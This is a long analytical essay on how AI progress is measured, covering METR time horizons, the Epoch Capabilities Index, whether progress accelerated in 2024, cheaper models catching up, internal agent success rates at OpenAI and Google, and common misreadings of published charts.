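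Schaeffer and colleagues were right that many of the published jumps depended on the metric, but individual models sometimes learn things abruptly. Someone who wants warning of a new ability should watch the smooth measures and, where affordable, train several models of each size. A model that gets 89% of the digits in a sum right is no use to someone who needs them all to be correct, so for that person the jump in perfect answers is the important part of the chart.

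### A straight line and an exponential from the same results

The contrast between the ECI and the time horizon also comes largely from a transformation. If METR's chart showed the share of tasks each model completes instead of its horizon, the exponential would disappear. The share has risen in roughly a straight line, with a steeper one since 2024. About six extra percentage points go with each doubling of the horizon, so the relationship is approximately

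horizon ≈ h₀·2^(s/6)

where s is the percentage of tasks completed and h₀ is a constant. A model that goes from 40% to 70% gains five doublings, which makes its horizon 32 times as long.

The six-point figure follows fairly directly from the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks took people from one second to 16 hours, a range of about 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, and each model could do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, each doubling of the horizon would add a sixteenth of the tasks, or 6.25 points.

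The same results can therefore be drawn as a straight line or an exponential, and somebody has to decide which better represents ability. The exponential trend is still real, because METR timed people separately from testing the models, and the time people needed could have turned out to be unrelated to what the models could do.

Two Claude models show why a straight line might describe the growth in AI ability better than a steepening curve. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to minutes, the upgrade would have added nearly one and a half times as much ability as all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is very hard to believe of a step between two versions of the same product.

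The upgrade looks more reasonable when measured in doublings. The increase from Opus 4.5's 293 minutes to 719 is about 1.3 doublings, while the increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 293 is about 6.4. The upgrade was about a fifth as large as the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which is still a lot.

Opus 4.6 is an extreme example because its horizon was above the trend and very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, its gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But other models can produce the same effect, because whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest increase is larger than all the earlier ones combined, and METR's horizons have been doubling every few months.

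The exponential growth in AI time horizons may reflect how human task times scale with difficulty more than how AI improves. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a more able person finishes in a fraction of the time. METR's own engineers did some jobs on its code about ten times as fast as the people it hired to do them so it could time them, though hardly anyone would call the engineers ten times as intelligent. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, an AI that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

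Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores give some support for using doublings, because they explain 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. But the scores come from a logistic model, so which steps count as equal depends partly on the choice of curve, as in the ECI.

### When minutes are the right unit

A defender of the exponential can reply that a task's value depends on its length. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do a two-day job instead of a one-day job may be worth twice as much to them. On this view, Opus 4.6 could have added more value than all earlier improvements combined, whatever one thinks of its intelligence.

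The reply is good, but how widely it applies depends on where the value comes from. Suppose a company splits a 16-hour project into pieces a model can handle, and a person checks each piece. The table assumes every check costs the same.

| Length of task the model can handle | Checks needed | Checks saved by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | |
| 2 hours | 8 | 8 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 4 |
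| 8 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 1 |

For this company, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. Another company might have projects that nobody can split up. For that company, a model with an 8-hour horizon could be nearly useless and one with a 16-hour horizon very valuable. Economic value needn't be proportional to minutes, even though minutes are a natural unit for it.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

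A steeper line is the usual evidence that progress has accelerated, and the lines for the ECI and the time horizon both steepened at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best ECI score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time-horizon data accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

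Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four metrics and checked how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. The ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of faster progress since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one steeper than the other, gave the best predictions for these three.

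Progress may have sped up because reasoning models arrived in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and because developers were putting more effort into reinforcement learning. But new tests also arrived in that period, and they could have changed the slope of both lines even if progress had continued at the same pace.

The concern with the ECI is that adding newer benchmarks tilts the index towards the strengths of the newest models. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. The newer benchmarks also separate models of similar ability more sharply. Their average slope is about 1.5 times that of the older ones, or twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that pulls the slopes closer together. The index corrects for this difference properly only if its logistic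 curve has the right shape.

METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. About a quarter are very short, single actions in software work, while most of the rest are longer jobs made up of many such actions. By the pᵀ arithmetic, a small improvement on each action produces a much bigger improvement on a long job. Models that improved at a constant rate would therefore gain slowly on the short tasks and faster once they reached the long ones. The line does become steeper after models have completed about a quarter of the tasks.

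If so, the ECI and the time horizon don't confirm each other, because both began to rely on sharper tests around when reasoning models appeared. This also explains Barry's odd result that Opus 4.6's horizon falls if it passes every short task. One curve has to fit both short and long tasks, and removing the failures on short tasks lets the curve fit the steeper pattern of the long tasks.

WeirdML, the fourth metric in Epoch AI's comparison, is a useful check on this explanation because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. It showed no acceleration, as expected if the explanation is right. But one benchmark of machine-learning problems could miss a real change in other kinds of work.

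According to Epoch AI, ECI scores have risen more than twice as fast for reasoning models as for non-reasoning ones. If the new benchmarks had only stretched the scale, scores should have risen faster for both types of model. But benchmarks that favour reasoning would also produce this gap, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap would remain on a more balanced set of tests.

The timing weakens the case that reasoning models caused METR's faster trend. A participant in the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that a fit with two straight lines puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, about half a year before o1-preview. Several models that didn't use step-by-step reasoning are also on the faster line. Epoch AI's date for the turning point is much later, in October 2024, so the data only loosely determine when it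 happened.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis doesn't settle the matter either. They allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with human time, and their ability scores still followed METR's chart almost exactly, so uneven difficulty probably didn't create the bend. But they also made the disputed assumption that all tasks separate AIs equally sharply.

Some real acceleration seems likely, because reasoning models brought large improvements on many kinds of problem. The estimate that progress nearly doubled in speed is much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* bases it on the two years before and after the change, and Epoch AI warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has since announced the index's move to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026 to give better-justified uncertainty. A stronger test would run models from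 before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tasks with similar slopes from easy to hard.

### Do cheaper models catch up?

Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of metric can also determine who appears to be winning. They compare a frontier developer, which multiplies its spending on training every year, with one that spends the same amount each year. Both benefit from better chips and methods. They call a metric "meek" if the gap between the two developers on that metric eventually closes and "mighty" if it doesn't.

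In their illustration, chips improve by a factor of 1.36 a year, methods and data improve by a factor of 2.8, and the frontier developer's spending grows by a factor of 3. Effective compute then grows 3.8-fold a year for a developer with a fixed budget and 11.4-fold for the frontier developer. On a log scale, the fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows about 55% as fast as the frontier developer's. After ten years it reaches the level the frontier developer reached after five and a half, and its lag in years keeps growing.

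Whether it also falls behind in performance depends on the metric. Fogelson and colleagues combined these growth rates with METR's original trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months, and assumed that both developers started at GPT-4's level in March 2023. Their formulas give the following results.

| Years after March 2023 | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | 50% horizon, frontier | 50% horizon, fixed budget |
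|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours |
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 99.97% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the gap between the two developers grows from 22 points to 26 and then shrinks to less than 3. Measured by task length, the same gap grows from 42 minutes to many thousands of hours. These figures illustrate the mathematics and aren't forecasts. Actual time horizons have grown faster than this.

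The gap in success rates has to close because nobody can score above 100%. As the frontier developer nears that limit, its score can barely rise, while the other developer's score keeps improving. The same is true of any *bounded* metric (one with a ceiling), as long as performance never falls when compute increases, because both developers approach the same ceiling, though at different speeds.

A time horizon is *unbounded*, since a task can always be longer. Suppose a task takes n steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability q = (1 − ε)ⁿ. Solving for n gives

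n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q)/ε

because ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε when errors are rare. At a 50% chance of success, −ln(q) is 0.693.

| Error rate per step | Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Cutting a system's error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the tasks it can complete become ten times as long. The next tenfold cut adds only 0.09 points and again makes the tasks ten times as long. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks the system can complete at every error rate, but each tenfold cut in errors still makes them ten times as long.

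Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use such a model. One checks its code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. Eventually, this engineer will hardly notice the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job at an acceptable risk of failure, and will keep benefiting from the most expensive models.

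### Where the boundary lies

The gap can close even if a metric has no upper limit. For metrics that grow in a reasonably regular way, though, this happens only if the metric rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The double logarithm of compute grows extraordinarily slowly. The logarithm of compute is roughly the number of digits it has, and taking the logarithm again gives roughly the number of digits in that number. If a metric followed this double logarithm exactly, compute would have to go from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ calculations to add one unit, and the gap between the two developers would settle at a constant size. Almost any unbounded metric that people use rises faster.

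A metric that rises with the ordinary logarithm of compute, as the ECI roughly does, is well above the boundary. In the illustration, the frontier developer gains about 10.6 tenfold steps of effective compute in ten years and the other developer gains 5.8. If each step adds the same number of points, the gap between their scores widens every year. Cheaper models could therefore fall further behind on the ECI while catching up on every benchmark in the index.

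A chess program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so it has caught up with the best computers in its win rate against people. But it may still be falling behind in its odds of beating the strongest program.

Changing the metric can also reverse the apparent direction of progress. Suppose that every year a model's rate of harmful behaviour halves, but the damage per instance triples because the model is more capable and has more responsibility. Expected harm then grows by 50% a year even though the failure rate keeps improving.

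These results concern the long run and depend on several assumptions. Frontier spending has to keep growing exponentially, which it can't do for long unless revenue grows too. Chip improvements and new methods also have to reach everyone. If frontier developers keep their best ideas secret, others will catch up more slowly on bounded metrics, but they will still catch up eventually if some progress is shared. The calculation for n also assumes that errors are independent, whereas a real model may correct a mistake or repeat it throughout the task.

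The comparison leaves out cases where only rank matters. If each contract goes to the best model, the frontier developer can win every one with a lead of a hundredth of a point. The comparison also simplifies by giving the other developer a fixed budget. Cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive ones within a year, but many of their makers have also been increasing their spending.

### Export controls and concentration of power

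Countries that restrict exports of advanced chips hope to limit what a rival's AI can do. If the ability in question has a ceiling, the restrictions can only delay the rival, as long as its chips and methods keep improving exponentially. The delay is longer for more advanced abilities. In Fogelson and colleagues' illustration, a developer with a fixed budget takes about 3.6 years to reach a level that the frontier reaches in two, and about 9.1 years to reach one that the frontier reaches in five.

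Many dangerous uses may have a threshold of this kind. Once a model can reliably guide a beginner through making a dangerous substance, a better model adds little to the harm. Restricting compute would then delay the spread of this ability without preventing it, and governments would need to use the delay to prepare other defences. Cyberattacks may be different, since more compute could let an attacker reach more targets or adapt faster than the defenders, and neither advantage has an obvious limit.

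If the valuable abilities are unbounded, chip restrictions could preserve a lead for as long as the difference in spending continues. The same advantage would let a few rich companies or countries decide who may use the best systems and on what terms. Bounded abilities would spread to many more developers, which would reduce the concentration of power but make dangerous uses harder to control. Fogelson and colleagues expect a mixture, with abilities concentrated in some fields and widely shared in others.

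A government may therefore conclude that its chip restrictions are failing if it looks at benchmark scores, or that they are working if it looks at time horizons. More data on the same two metrics won't resolve this, because the government has to decide whether it wants to stop a rival from reaching a certain level of capability or to keep the rival behind.

### Choosing a scale by what the user values

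The right transformation depends on what the chart's user cares about. Suppose a company uses an AI to prepare 1,000 payslips a month, and a new version cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. Accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points, the average number of wrong payslips a month falls from ten to one, and the chance of a month with no errors rises from 0.004% to 37%.

If staff check every payslip anyway, the new version saves the company little, and the small rise in accuracy gives a fair impression of its value. If each mistake costs about the same to fix, the company should look at the number of mistakes, which has fallen by 90%. If a single error would force it to redo the whole payroll, the company should look at the share of months without errors, which has risen from almost none to more than a third.

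Nobody has a single list of costs like this for AI as a whole. Fogelson and colleagues suggest studying how revenue grows with compute, because revenue reflects what customers will pay for and determines whether developers can keep increasing their spending. Revenue is a sensible addition to test scores, but competition can lower prices while models improve, so revenue needs as much interpretation as the other measures.

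## Do gains on test tasks carry over to ordinary work?

A computer program can mark most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons and the ECI. Employers who look at charts of these measures usually want to know how much of their own work a model could do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people repeatedly posting METR's chart on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how their models perform inside the companies, so readers can now compare the charts with some real work.

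### What tests leave out

METR's tasks are tidier than most office work. The instructions are clear, so a model never has to infer what a client wants, and there are no colleagues to consult. Feedback is also fast, because running the code shows within seconds whether it works.

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) uses email to show how much context matters. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and the best model at the time could do about half of METR's hour-long tasks, yet people were still writing their own emails. Models could produce a plausible reply faster than any person. But the emails in Ho's inbox were about, for example, a possible job or an earlier conversation, and a useful reply depended on facts and preferences that the model didn't know. It is easy to give a model access to a calendar, but giving it access to every conversation in the office would mean recording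 them all, which would raise privacy problems.

Developers can also train models more easily on work that a program can mark, which excludes judgements such as whether a research direction is good. Epoch AI found its evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In January 2026, METR changed the software that runs its tests and compared five models on the same tasks with both versions. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of the variation is noise, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, so their results depended partly on the tools and prompts. A company that spends months fitting a model into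 its own systems may get better results from it than a test shows. Its staff can also finish a job that the model got nearly right, which would count as a failure on a test.

It's still unclear which features of a task most affect how well models do on it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR’s time horizon* used transcripts of METR's tests to check several explanations for why models are much stronger at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them, probably because of limits in the data and the method.

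### Tasks that call for judgement

When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included more tasks that call for judgement. For one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The same article says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

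Both findings can be true if the grading standard is lower than usefulness, since a competent design may still not be worth running. A chart of the number of useful designs would stay at zero, while a chart of the grades would rise.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), which it had included in its September tests of Opus 5.5. The dataset, from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper et al., 2026), contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by humans. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, such as correctness, clarity and strength.

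*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that the model rates the same critiques and is penalised according to how far its ratings are from the human's. Overall quality accounts for half the penalty. If the human gives a critique 0.6 for overall quality and the model gives it 0.8 but agrees on everything else, the penalty is 0.1. The measure therefore rewards agreement with a particular rater, and it would penalise a model for noticing a real flaw that the rater had missed.

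Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at hard-to-check tasks with AI improving slowly at them. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks, although conceptual reasoning, creative writing and research taste may be improving more slowly than other abilities. The better grades for evaluation design fit this view, but two verbal grades a year apart can't show whether models improved as fast at designing evaluations as at programming.

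### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often AI agents completed the tasks its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The first two rows of the table show the success rates, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other two rows are a rough calculation with METR's formula, which treats every task in a group as if it took a typical time for that group (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

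| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take people 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The odds of success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they come from extrapolating the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table.

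The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed. If half the tasks in March were ones that no agent could do, and researchers then stopped delegating them, the success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the models. Researchers could also have handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks.

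That September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents still failed at about two-thirds of the delegated tasks that take four to eight hours. Both can be true because a system that completes some very long tasks may fail at many shorter ones.

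Google's figures seem to be similar to OpenAI's. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives ratios that imply 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research, but that people remain involved and the whole process is not speeding up significantly.

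### Naam's comparison

Naam compared these internal horizons with much longer ones from well-known charts and forecasts. Some came from converting models' ECI scores into METR time horizons, and others from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that forecast very rapid progress. All the ratios below are for 80% success.

| Horizon from charts or forecasts | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
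|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the ECI, for matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Inferred from the ECI, for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Naam doesn't blame METR or the forecasters, who had no such data from real work when they started.

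Small errors in the models' ECI scores can't explain the ratio of 33, although the conversion from the ECI is an obvious weak point. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out. At that rate, a ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

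Naam's conversion may still exaggerate time horizons. It puts the 80% horizon of September's best models at 26.7 hours, almost the same as the 27 hours that METR reported in November for 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, so METR would probably have measured a much shorter 80% horizon than Naam inferred.

Comparing 50% horizons avoids the conversion. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's October success rates imply. This comparison is also rough, because the models and months don't match exactly, but it suggests that much of the gap would remain with a better method.

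Some of the tasks at OpenAI and Google may also have been impossible, for instance if an experiment relied on data that no longer existed. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its tests, but real work isn't screened this way.

Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. If β in METR's formula is 2/3, the impossible tasks reduce the model's measured 80% horizon to an eighth of what it would otherwise be, but reduce its 50% horizon by only about 40%. Accounting for an eightfold error would lower Naam's ratio from 33 to about 4.

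Whether to count impossible tasks depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to measure ability, counting them makes it unfair to compare a company's internal time horizon with METR's. But an employer still has to deal with impossible tasks, and cares whether a model reports the problem after ten minutes or spends all day producing something useless.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company hadn't published comparable figures. Such a lead could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models from any company. It would explain much less of the ratios of 33 and 41, which use matching models.

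The best outside evidence about Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The 1.9 figure also comes from benchmarks, so it can't show whether Claude handles ordinary work better than its rivals do.

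### A fixed delay or a growing gap?

A large gap between performance on tests and at work can mean only a short delay if both improve at the same rate. In a 2025 comment on Ho's essay, METR's Thomas Kwa predicted that tasks closer to economic output would be harder by a constant factor, but that performance on them would improve at similar rates. If so, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about a year and a half at METR's current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, close to Todd's estimate of a couple of years.

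Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates, the 80% horizon also grew far more slowly than that, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's trend but still fast. Companies may therefore see rapid progress if they can use a model that succeeds half the time, but very little if they need four successes out of five.

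The size of the gap also depends on how well human time measures difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. The internal 80% horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall in this range, so if the same is true of ordinary tasks, a slightly better model could have a much longer horizon. Part of Naam's ratio would then result from measuring difficulty in human time rather than from a large difference in ability.

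Outside software, the problem may be worse. Mertens and colleagues found in 2026 that, across a broad range of economic tasks, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether AI succeeds at it. When success depends only weakly on task length, small changes in success rate produce large changes in the time horizon. If a model's success rate at one task length rises from 50% to 60%, its 50% horizon grows 1.8-fold when β, the strength of that dependence, is 2/3, but 7.6-fold when β is 0.2. For such work, the success rate on each type of task is easier to interpret than a time horizon.

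### Time saved

Measuring time saved takes into account the help a person gives the model, which a test of the model alone leaves out. It also counts partly finished work, since an agent that fails a task may still save its user several hours by doing most of it.

The measured speed-up depends on the performance level chosen as the target. In METR's pilot study, the target was the level that participants with the older model reached in eight hours. An easier or harder target could have given a speed-up other than 1.8, even with the same participants and models.

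Speeding up one part of a project may not speed up the whole by much. Suppose programming takes up half of a ten-week project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The programming then takes half a week instead of five, but the rest still takes five weeks, so the project takes 5.5 weeks and is only 1.8 times as fast. In its September report, OpenAI said its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that it expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

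### Usage

Usage figures come from ordinary work, and companies can collect them every day. Unlike test scores, they show that people are choosing to use a model. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase. That is about 46 hours in a day, which is possible because several agents can run at once. But running time measures activity rather than results, since a slow agent that keeps making mistakes can run for longer than a fast one that gets the job done.

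The dollar value of usage can also change when the amount of research done does not. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, based on the list prices it charges outside customers. If it halved those prices, the same usage would be worth $1,200. If a new model needed twice as many tokens for the same work, the value would rise to $4,800 at the original prices.

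OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. This comes closer to measuring value, but the choice was hypothetical, and people may answer differently if they have to lose colleagues. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Tasks that take people longer count for more, so the share depends on estimates of human time, and Claude provides some of the ratings. The 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates, which measure how often agents succeed at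 tasks.

### Revenue

Revenue covers many kinds of work that no benchmark includes, and it shows that customers thought a model was worth paying for. But a chart of revenue combines how many customers there are, how much they use the models and what price they pay.

Revenue can fall while models become more useful. If a developer cuts its price per task by 90% and customers then buy eight times as many tasks, its revenue falls by 20%. Competition can force such price cuts, and most of the benefit of better models then goes to customers rather than to the developer.

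Revenue depends on adoption as well as ability. It can grow every year without the model improving, as more companies sign up. A much better model may bring in little at first, because companies have to reorganise their work before they can use it. Ho points out that automation has often required such reorganisation.

Accounting choices can change a developer's reported revenue even when its sales stay the same. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $20, one developer might record $100 as revenue and another $80. Switching from the second method to the first would raise reported revenue by 25%. Companies also often quote *annualised* revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a developer normally takes in $3 billion a month but receives $4 billion in one month because of a one-off contract, its annualised revenue rises from $36 billion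 to $48 billion, even though it received only $1 billion extra.

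## How are published charts of AI progress misread, and what designs help?

METR's time-horizon chart is the best-documented case, because journalists have asked the people who make it what readers get wrong. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) quotes the remark in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* and suggests that measures generally lose precision as they become memes. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review later blamed the misreadings on the complexity of what the chart measures.

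### Hours, success rates and software

The vertical axis of METR's time-horizon chart shows how many hours tasks take people, so an agent that works four times as fast as a person finishes a 12-hour task in three hours. Many readers take the hours to be how long an AI can work by itself, which is the first misunderstanding Thomas Kwa lists in a note for METR.

Critics of the chart can also confuse how long a task takes people with how long a model runs. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the rise in time horizons "might just mean AIs are being run for longer". Running a model for longer can raise its time horizon, since more inference compute can help it solve harder tasks. But METR sets the task lengths by timing people, so a model that took twice as long over the same tasks and solved no more of them would stay at the same height on the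 chart.

The 50% success rate can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. The Sky News story *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (Coast FM, 2026) pointed out that a business wouldn't last long if it handed its operations to an AI that completed a task half the time, and that even 80% wouldn't be close to enough for full automation. If a job consists of five tasks in a row and one failure ruins it, a model that succeeds at each task half the time will finish the job 3% of the time, and one that succeeds at each task 80% of the time will finish it 33% of the time. But a model does better on tasks shorter than its horizon, so the 50% rate doesn't mean that it fails at half of all tasks.

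Kwa also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. The model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. If a project needs four interventions instead of eight, but each takes 50% longer, the total time people spend on them falls by only a quarter.

The most common overstatement is to treat results on software tasks as if they applied to all work. Thompson's first "myth" is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over every human job. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes social media posts that applied METR's software results to tasks in general. METR had not done this in its paper, and none of the posts he saw considered that other kinds of work might be different. The Sky News story said that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly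 every seven months, when METR had found that the length of the mostly software-related tasks AI could complete was doubling.

METR's own results are a reason for caution here. Its 2025 paper rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test. Transformer points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models are long out of date, so the 30% figure doesn't show how current models perform. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

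Even within software, the time a task takes a human isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs. OpenAI found no correlation on it between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. Kwa doesn't know why.

METR's staff correct these misreadings but still take AI progress seriously. Joel Becker, who also works there, told Sky News that the situation was serious, that progress was accelerating, and that understanding the trend had been the reason for deciding to stop paying into a pension. Thompson thinks a more careful reading of the chart suggests that AI will be more chaotic than sceptics believe but have less economic impact than most enthusiasts predict.

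### What a shared picture leaves out

METR's results look very different on linear and log axes. The table gives the heights of three models on a chart 10 centimetres tall.

| Model | 50% horizon | Height on a linear axis from 0 to 12 hours | Height on a log axis from 1 minute to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 0.05 cm | 1.9 cm |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.8 cm | 6.2 cm |
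| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 10 cm | 10 cm |

Readers who see only the linear version could think that almost nothing happened until 2025, while those who see only the log version could miss that 11 of the 12 hours came after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Error bars are also hard to fit on the linear version. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its bar would extend 54 hours above the dot and less than 7 hours below it. To fit the whole bar, the axis would have to cover five and a half times the range, which would squash the other models even further. On a log axis, the bar extends only about twice as far up as down. Anyone drawing a linear version therefore has a practical reason to leave out the error bars, even though they are widest for the newest models, which attract the most attention.

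METR's staff do not treat these dots as exact. Becker told Sky News, "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there." Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally either.

A screenshot also doesn't show later corrections. Thompson reports that in February 2026, METR put the latest Anthropic model at more than 14 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours. METR's page has a dated list of such changes, but a screenshot posted in February still shows the old number. The warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from May, so earlier screenshots lack that too.

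The page also warns that METR can't test every notable model. At one point in 2026, the models without an estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A reader who doesn't know this could mistake a gap between dots for a pause in progress, when METR may just not have tested the models released in that period.

### Is the improvement exponential?

In March 2026, the management professor Ethan Mollick, in *The Shape of the Thing* (2026), described AI as improving exponentially. Mollick cited METR's chart and told readers who disliked it that most graphs of AI ability "have that same curve". As evidence, Mollick drew four more charts, with an exponential curve through the scores on each:

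- GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions
- GDPval, in which experts compare AI's work with that of experienced professionals
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from academics
- Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to Mollick, mainly objects that all four scores are percentages, which cannot exceed 100%, while an exponential curve has no upper limit. The GDPval curve doubled every 237 days and had reached 87% on 5 March, so it would pass 100% around 21 April and be above 190% by early December.

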